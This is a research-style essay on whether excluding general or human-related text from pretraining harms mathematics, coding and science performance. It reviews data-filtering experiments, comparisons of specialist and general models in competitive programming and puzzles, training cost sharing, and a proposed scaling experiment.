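The average fell by half a point with the strictest filter and rose with the other three. Most of the rise came from LAMBADA, and chance could explain much of it. MMLU scores fell slightly with all four filters, perhaps partly because the test includes biology questions. Filtering added at most 0.83% to the training compute.

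These results suggest that a developer can filter a small subject out of the training data while losing almost no general capability. But O'Brien and colleagues report no separate tests of mathematics or coding, and they did not train the models to be competitive with others of their size. The unfiltered model scored only 20 points above guessing on MMLU, so it may have been too weak for the benchmarks to reveal any damage to advanced reasoning.

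### Filtering single tokens

Deleting whole documents also removes useful text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine from a collection of educational web pages while keeping biology. Their document classifier marked 18% of pages as medical, but only half the tokens on those pages were about medicine.

Another classifier therefore judged each token in its context, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. The tokens it labeled as medical were then either masked or removed. Masking let the model read these tokens but did not train it to predict them. Removal also replaced each one with a placeholder, so the model never saw it.

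Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on compute-optimal amounts of data. They measured the loss of medical ability by how much compute a model trained on unfiltered data would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered model. For the largest model, this was about 1/7,000 of the filtered model's compute with token removal and about 1/30 with document filtering. Both methods removed medical ability more effectively as models grew.

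Filtering did little harm to subjects other than medicine. After post-training, the largest models with token filtering did slightly worse on MMLU's biology questions, but Rathi and Radford saw no effect on the other sciences or on non-scientific subjects. They show these scores in charts and give no exact figure for the loss in biology. In models with 521 million parameters, filtering tokens harmed biology less than filtering documents when both removed the same amount of medical ability.

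Rathi and Radford also varied how readily the classifier marked a token as medical, so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Heavier filtering made the models worse at everything, including the subjects it was meant to keep. Larger models could learn more about those subjects from the remaining text, but they still lost more ability in them when the filter removed more.

The filter has to be in place from the start. Introducing it 40% of the way through training made it roughly ten times less effective, so a developer who wants the full benefit must pretrain a new model instead of reusing a general one. Rathi and Radford also tested a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model. At the largest size, that model relearned medicine from one-thirteenth as many tokens as the model trained with token removal. They did not test pruning, but the result is another reason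 to doubt that removing knowledge after training works as well as filtering the data beforehand.

### Why text about people would cost more to remove

Both experiments removed specialised subjects and left most of the corpus intact. Text about people is much harder to separate from the rest. In Rathi and Radford's collection, about 77% of documents contained at least one token that their classifier marked as medical. The classifier makes mistakes, and these were educational pages, but if medicine alone appears in three quarters of them, human affairs in general must appear in nearly all. Neither paper measured that share.

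The amount of text removed also affects how large the model can be. Under the 20-to-1 rule, the compute for the largest compute-optimal run is proportional to the square of the available tokens. If O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter removed 8.42% of the tokens as well as of the documents, that compute would fall by about 16%. If excluding text about people removed 80% of the tokens, a figure used here only for illustration, it would fall to 1/25 of the original. Neither experiment tested a shortage of this kind.

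The medical filter hurt biology most because biology is closest to medicine. Human affairs overlap with almost every subject, so a filter for them could do wider damage. Economics and medicine are partly about people, school mathematics uses stories about shopping and travel, and programmers explain bugs to one another. Filtering out human affairs would also remove some of the question-and-answer threads that Ruis and colleagues found influential in reasoning.

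Filtering tokens might keep the equations in such a thread while excluding the conversation around them. But if the conversation is only masked, the model still processes it, and Rathi and Radford warn that the model may form internal representations of it. If the conversation is removed, the model might be trained on a correct equation without the question it answers.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. An understanding of people is probably more like a general tendency, since a model could infer what people want from recipes, product reviews and bug reports. A developer would therefore have to filter heavily to remove it, and heavy filtering harmed performance in every subject in the medical experiment.

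The medical experiment also kept much of the text that a STEM AI developer would want to remove. Rathi and Radford deliberately did not count psychology, mental illness, childcare or health policy as medical, so the models that retained their scores in other sciences had still been trained on plenty of text about how people think and behave.

### Has anyone removed social text and tested mathematics?

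A limited search found no experiment that removed social or psychological material from a general corpus and then measured performance in mathematics or coding. Several studies removed something related, with mixed results.

*MobileLLM-R1* (2025) reports the effect of leaving out one training dataset at a time on models with under a billion parameters. Leaving out FineWeb-Edu, the educational web collection that Rathi and Radford used, harmed the prediction of code, mathematics and general knowledge the most. Leaving out Wikipedia made little difference to code or mathematics. This is mildly encouraging for a STEM AI because Wikipedia contains a lot of history and biography, but the models could still learn about people from the web pages. FineWeb-Edu contains both social text and science lessons, so the result does not show which of them was useful.

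*Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (2024) made a trained model forget one collection of its training data at a time. Mathematical reasoning depended heavily on mathematical text and code, and programming depended only on those two. This suggests that social text matters little for either skill. However, the model had learned from all the data before forgetting any of it, so it may have kept general skills that it first acquired from the forgotten text.

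Zhao and colleagues removed code or mathematics from the training data, but not social text. They found that when the training budget is fixed, training on one subject can lower performance in another. For example, including code was associated with lower scores on tests of knowledge. Removing social text could therefore even improve mathematics, if the developer had enough fresh scientific text to replace it.

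Filtering may make models worse when data are scarce. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, with enough compute, models trained on a whole pool of web pages did better than models trained on any of the filtered versions tested. Large models benefited from text that developers usually consider poor. The filters selected text by quality rather than subject, but the result makes it risky to assume that apparently irrelevant text contributes nothing.

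A direct test would compare three models of the same size: one trained on a full corpus, one trained on that corpus without its text about people, and one trained on it without an equal amount of randomly chosen text. If removing the text about people hurt performance in mathematics more than removing random text did, the loss would come from the content of the deleted text and not just from having less training data.

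## Whether general models pull further ahead with scale

A science-only model that is slightly weaker than a general one could fall much further behind as developers spend more on training. Competitive programming is a good test case, because both DeepMind and OpenAI built specialised systems for it and later beat them with systems that relied more on a general model.

### AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2

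*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind system for programming contests, in which entrants race to solve algorithmic puzzles and a server runs their programs on hidden tests. The team pretrained AlphaCode on 715 gigabytes of public code in 12 programming languages, then fine-tuned it on about 13,000 contest problems with human solutions. AlphaCode therefore learned from almost no general web text, although the contest problems were in English.

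For each new problem, AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs. It discarded the 99% or so that failed the example tests in the problem statement, grouped the rest by how they behaved, and submitted at most ten. In ten contests from December 2021, each with over 5,000 participants, it ranked in the top 54.3% on average.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor to AlphaCode that started from Gemini Pro, a general model. AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 problems from 12 newer contests, while AlphaCode solved 25%. On average, AlphaCode 2 did better than an estimated 85% of contestants, compared with 46% for AlphaCode. With about 100 programs per problem, it performed as well as AlphaCode did with a million.

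Google DeepMind calls the switch to Gemini "key", but the team also enlarged and cleaned the set of contest problems, added a second round of fine-tuning on better data, sampled from a family of models, stopped writing solutions in Python, and trained another copy of Gemini Pro to pick the most promising programs. The report does not measure the effect of each change separately. It also omits Gemini Pro's size and training compute, so extra compute may explain as much of the improvement as broader data.

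The original AlphaCode paper contains a better test of the data's effect. Li and colleagues pretrained versions of a model with about a billion parameters on different datasets, then fine-tuned each on contest problems. The table gives the share of 117 held-out problems that each version solved with ten submissions, chosen from increasing numbers of generated programs.

| Pretraining data | 1,000 programs | 10,000 programs | 100,000 programs |
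|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 7.0% | 10.5% |
| Python code only | 5.8% | 11.1% | 15.5% |
| MassiveText (mostly ordinary text, some code) | 9.7% | 16.1% | 21.2% |
| Code in all 12 languages | 12.4% | 17.3% | 21.5% |

Training on code worked better than training on the general collection, but its lead shrank from about three problems to less than one as the number of programs grew. General text was a surprisingly good substitute for code and clearly better than Python alone, although the Python version was also fine-tuned only on Python and could write nothing else. Still, nothing in the experiment suggests that a developer training only on code was at a disadvantage. If the breadth of Gemini's training data helped AlphaCode 2, the benefit either appeared at a larger scale or came from text that MassiveText lacked.

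### Contest training against a stronger general model

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a contest specialist with a later general model. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1, a general language model, to reason at length. The team continued that training on difficult programming problems to make the specialist, o1-ioi. They also designed a selection procedure much like AlphaCode's, which took 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped them automatically and used a learned score to choose among them.

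The later model, o3, was trained with more reinforcement learning and used no selection procedure designed for programming contests. The table gives each system's rating on Codeforces, the main contest site, where ratings work much like those in chess.

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (general model without this reasoning training) | 808 |
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, without the selection procedure | 1807 |
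| o1-ioi, with the full procedure | 2214 |
| o3, early version | 2724 |

On a chess-style scale, a lead of 510 points means that o3 should finish ahead of o1-ioi about 95% of the time. o3 also did better on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. With the official limit of 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600 and o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. o1-ioi, the specialist model, needed 10,000 submissions per problem to reach 362.14. OpenAI also found that o3 had learned to check its own work by writing a slow but simple solution and comparing that solution's answers with those of a faster program.

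All these models had general pretraining, so the comparison tests only specialised post-training and is not evidence against training a model on science from the start. OpenAI also trained o3 with far more compute than o1. When the starting model stayed the same, specialising raised the rating from 1673 to 2214, and similar contest training might well have improved o3.

Selection procedures designed by people can still help. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used one to bring gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, to a gold-medal score at the 2025 Olympiad.

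GPT-4o's rating is evidence against crediting general pretraining with these gains. AlphaCode had a higher estimated rating, 1238, two years before GPT-4o's release. The contests were different and AlphaCode had up to a million attempts at each problem, but general pretraining alone evidently did not make GPT-4o a good contest programmer. OpenAI attributes most of the later rise to reinforcement learning. A STEM AI developer could also use reinforcement learning, since a computer can check the answers, although a model without general pretraining might gain less from it.

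A restricted model would still have had to improve very quickly to keep up. The ratings rose from AlphaCode's 1238 to o3's 2724 in just over three years. In September 2025, a version of Gemini reached gold-medal level at the world finals of the main university programming contest. *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Breuer, 2025) reports that it solved one problem that no university team solved. General models had overtaken AlphaProof at the mathematics Olympiad that summer.

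### A tiny specialist in puzzles

For a while in 2025, a model with 7 million parameters seemed to show that a specialist could beat much larger language models at reasoning. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained this Tiny Recursive Model from scratch, only on puzzles. The main test was ARC-AGI, where each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid.

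The model keeps a draft answer *y* and a set of working values *z*. A two-layer network updates *z* six times using the puzzle and the current draft, then revises *y*, and repeats this cycle many times. Reusing the same small network gives the effect of a very deep one while using far fewer parameters.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
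| o3-mini, high setting | Not disclosed | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not disclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| A purpose-built system using Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 79.6% | 29.4% |

The work won first place among the papers submitted to the 2025 competition, according to the competition's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The model is remarkably efficient, but it never led the field, because Grok 4 was already well ahead of it in Jolicoeur-Martineau's own table. General models have since scored much higher. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that this general model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, though possibly on a different set of puzzles.

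The Tiny Recursive Model could not have kept up with general models just by getting larger. A two-layer network solved 87.4% of difficult Sudoku puzzles, while a four-layer one solved 79.5%. Both were trained on only 1,000 puzzles and shuffled variants of them. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes the drop to overfitting, probably because there was too little data.

The specialist was also narrow even among puzzles, since the version that did best on Sudoku solved none of the mazes. A version with a different design solved 85.3% of the mazes. DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini solved no mazes or Sudokus, but those language models are now old, and any model that can run programs could solve a Sudoku by writing a short search program.

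### Where specialised models have held up

Specialised models have done better in fields where the data are not naturally text. Rezaee reviewed 186 papers on nine kinds of data, including tables, networks, time series, molecules and proteins, and found no evidence that language models have generally replaced specialised designs. Language models that seemed to match a specialised design often did so because they had extra information, had probably seen the test data in training, or used other software for the calculation.

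One weakness of a language model is that it has to read its input in some order, even when the order means nothing. A list of who knows whom describes the same social network however the names are arranged. In an experiment that Rezaee cites, changing only how a network was written as text shifted accuracy by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. Specialised graph models avoid this because their design guarantees the same answer for every ordering.

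The forecasting experiment by Tan and colleagues weakens the case for language models just as much. Removing the language model from forecasting systems usually didn't reduce accuracy, and it made training and prediction up to a thousand times faster. Shuffling the past measurements barely changed the original systems' predictions, so those systems can hardly have been using the order properly. TiRex, a forecasting model with no language component, achieved the best results at the time on GIFT-Eval, a standard collection of forecasting tests.

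On tabular data, language models have an advantage when there are only a handful of labelled examples, but lose it as the number of examples grows. The benefit of English training data for learning Python followed the same pattern. TabPFN, a general model for small tables, matched carefully tuned conventional systems while running about 230 times faster. It learned from artificial tables, which might be allowed even under a ban on all human-generated data.

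Supporters of specialisation often point to protein structure and weather. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho et al., 2026) cites AlphaFold 2, which transformed protein structure prediction, and GraphCast, which surpassed traditional numerical weather models. Both show that a system can achieve a lot without learning from general text. But the traditional weather models were physical simulations, so GraphCast's success does not show how a general AI model trained with the same weather data would perform. Both systems are also several years old. More recent protein models such as SaProt still add information about three-dimensional structure to the sequence, which is evidence for adding biological data rather than English.

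Rezaee's review has some weaknesses as evidence. He screened the papers alone, and his agreement with an independent rater was moderate, at 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. About 40% of the works he cites are preprints without a confirmed peer-reviewed venue, and only two concern protein structure. Several of the experiments tested language models that are now a few generations old.

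The review compares designs more than training data, which is the more basic problem for this question. For example, MoLFormer, a standard sequence model trained on 1.1 billion molecules written as strings of symbols, outperformed specialised graph models on several chemistry tests. The review treats this as a success for the language-like approach over a specialised design, but for a STEM AI developer it is a success for restricted data, because the training strings contained no English.

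### Three ways a gap can grow

People who say that general models pull ahead with scale may mean any of three things:

- **Fixed domain data.** The gap grows when models get larger but the supply of scientific data stays the same.
- **Equal compute.** The gap grows when both developers increase their compute together and both have enough data.
- **Unequal investment.** The gap grows because general models attract more money, talent and computing power.

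A simple equation separates the effect of compute from the effect of data. Let S(C) be the loss of the best science-only model that a developer can train with compute C, and G(C) the loss of the best general model, both measured on the same scientific text. If the science-only developer has compute C_S and the general developer has C_G, then

S(C_S) − G(C_G) = [S(C_S) − S(C_G)] + [S(C_G) − G(C_G)]

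The left-hand bracket is the capability lost by having less compute, and the right-hand bracket is the capability lost by excluding general or human-generated data when compute is equal. Comparing finished systems gives only the total, and the loss from having less compute could grow every year even if excluding the data caused no loss.

The claim about fixed domain data has the best support. In the transfer law for Python, the same English pretraining substituted for more Python code in a larger model. The Tiny Recursive Model's overfitting is also consistent with the claim, since a larger network didn't help without more puzzles. But the claim matters only once scientific data are scarce. With the open collections, that happens somewhere around GPT-4's level of compute or beyond, depending on how well repeating the data works.

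At equal compute, there is less evidence, and some of it suggests the opposite. In the 2025 code experiments, any benefit from mixing in text faded as models grew. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) reports on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters that were further trained on legal, medical and accounting text in Portuguese. Under a fixed compute budget, the specialised versions beat the general ones at every size, and their advantage in compute grew with size, although the researchers had expected larger models to benefit less from specialising. The specialised versions all started from general models, so the result favours specialising late but doesn't show that early general training was unnecessary.

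Seto and colleagues' splitting law is weak evidence for the opposite, since it gave general training a larger share of the budget when the model was larger. But total compute was fixed, so the larger model also trained on fewer tokens, which may explain the larger share.

Leitão Filho and colleagues argue that a narrow model should outperform a general model of the same size because it does not divide its capacity among thousands of subjects. They expect its lead to grow as its field gets narrower. This argument depends on the subjects being mostly independent, which rules out the transfer that general training is supposed to provide. It also seems to imply that the narrow model's lead shrinks as models grow, since a larger model loses less by learning extra subjects.

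Their own specialist, Mini-Enedina, has 37.5 million parameters and was trained on 60,000 computer-generated examples to analyse how shafts bend. All its answers to the test problems passed automatic checks of their structure and numbers, though it often failed to stop correctly on the hardest ones. The team predicts that a 1-billion-parameter structural mechanics model would beat a 100-billion-parameter general model in that field. They did not compare Mini-Enedina with a general model fine-tuned on the same examples, which they acknowledge might do just as well.

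Unequal investment is the most obvious explanation for why general models overtook specialized ones in programming. The general models had better training methods, more compute and better data all at once. So although these cases are good evidence of what developers chose to build, we can infer little from them about what a restricted model could have done with the same resources.

### Sharing the cost of training

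General models attract investment partly because many products can share one training run. Suppose that pretraining a general model costs F and that adapting it to one use costs A. If u uses share the pretraining equally, the cost per use is

F/u + A

If nobody else can use a specialised model, its developers have to cover the whole training cost. As u grows, the general model's cost per use approaches A, so a specialist can end up more expensive per use even if it costs far less than F to train.

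Pretraining the largest PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations by the rough 6ND estimate, and training it further to make Minerva took another 8 × 10²². Galactica took about 3.2 × 10²³ in total. If 30 products had shared PaLM's pretraining equally (an illustrative number), Minerva's share plus its own further training would have been about 1.7 × 10²³ operations, roughly half of Galactica's total. The two totals would have been equal with about 11 products. With more products than that, Google could have had Minerva, the stronger mathematics model, for less compute than Galactica took.

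AlphaCode 2 is a small example of sharing a base model. Its team used Gemini Pro both to write programs and to judge them, and did not have to pay for a base model of its own. A developer of general models can do this again with every new base model, and revenue from chatbots or office software helps pay for the next one.

One limit of this argument is that a specialist may be much cheaper to run, and running cost matters more than training cost if people use the model billions of times. The forecasting systems whose language models were removed are an extreme example. Google DeepMind acknowledged that AlphaCode 2 was too costly to operate at scale, although much of that cost came from generating up to a million programs per problem.

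The cost of a science-only model can also be shared among many users. Chemists, physicists, engineers and programmers could all use the same base model, so it would have many more uses than Mini-Enedina. A single use could also pay for a whole training run if it were valuable enough. Hubinger's examples are protein folding and nanotechnology.

The size of the disadvantage also depends on whether the law requires every company to exclude general data. If one careful company excludes it while its rivals do not, the rivals can spread their costs over more customers. If a law applied the same exclusion to everyone, no rival would have that advantage, but the whole industry would lose revenue from uses that need general data and might spend less on research. In both cases, a science-only model loses the same amount of capability at equal compute.

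### How to test the equal-compute claim

Rezaee searched for studies that scaled language models and specialised models together and measured the gap between them, but found none. A falling loss for general models doesn't show that they are pulling ahead, because the specialised models' loss may be falling just as quickly. He proposes measuring the value of a specialised design in an experiment on artificial tasks whose structure becomes steadily more complex.

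In the nearest existing example, from physics, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained two kinds of transformer to model interactions between rigid bodies. One had the symmetries of the problem built into its design, and the other had to learn them. The models with built-in symmetry did better at every compute budget tested. The models without it could close the gap in data efficiency if they were trained on artificially varied examples with enough passes through the data. The best split of compute between model size and amount of training also differed between the two designs, so using the same split for both would have put one at a disadvantage.

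The same approach would work for training data. A team could train ordinary transformers from scratch at four compute budgets, using mixtures with 0%, 10%, 30% and 60% general text and the rest scientific text and code. The table gives starting points based on 20 tokens per parameter, and the team would adjust them for each mixture.

| Compute (operations) | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
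| 10²⁰ | 0.9 billion | 18 billion |
| 10²¹ | 2.9 billion | 58 billion |
| 10²² | 9.1 billion | 183 billion |
| 10²³ | 29 billion | 577 billion |

The open scientific collections contain about 1.6 trillion tokens, so even the largest science-only model could train without repeating data. A shortage of data would therefore not be mistaken for an effect of excluding general text. The team would also have to remove general text hidden in the scientific data, such as unrelated conversations in code repositories, or the two groups would differ less than intended.

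With perfect tuning, excluding general text can never improve the result, so the useful measurement is the best share of general text at each compute budget and how much it helps. The claim that general models pull further ahead with scale would have real support if both the share and the benefit rose with compute, but it would be wrong for these tests if the best share stayed at zero.

The benefit is easiest to interpret as a multiple of compute. Let m be the factor by which the science-only developer must increase compute to match the general model. If both losses approach the same floor E, with S(C) = E + aC⁻ᵖ and G(C) = E + bC⁻ᑫ, then

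m = (a/b)^(1/p) · C^(q/p − 1)

When p and q are equal, m is constant, so the exclusion raises the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. When q is larger, m grows with compute, but the growth can be hard to detect. With p = 0.15 and q = 0.16, a thousandfold increase in compute raises m by only about 60%. If the science-only model has a higher floor because it never learns something the tests require, no amount of compute will let it match a general model that has gotten below that floor.

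Loss alone would not show whether general models pull further ahead with scale, because Li and colleagues found that it poorly predicts how many contest problems a model solves. The team should give every model the same reinforcement learning on checkable problems, then test it on new programming, mathematics and science questions. Some questions should be in English and others in code or formal notation, to show whether general text improves the model's reasoning or only helps it understand the question.

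Training one model on each mixture at each budget would take about 4.4 × 10²³ operations in total, or roughly 2% of GPT-4's estimated training compute. Tuning, repeated runs and reinforcement learning could multiply that several times, but a large AI company could still afford it. Each of the largest models would be trained with only 1/200 of GPT-4's compute, so the experiment could miss a benefit from general text that appears only at a larger scale.
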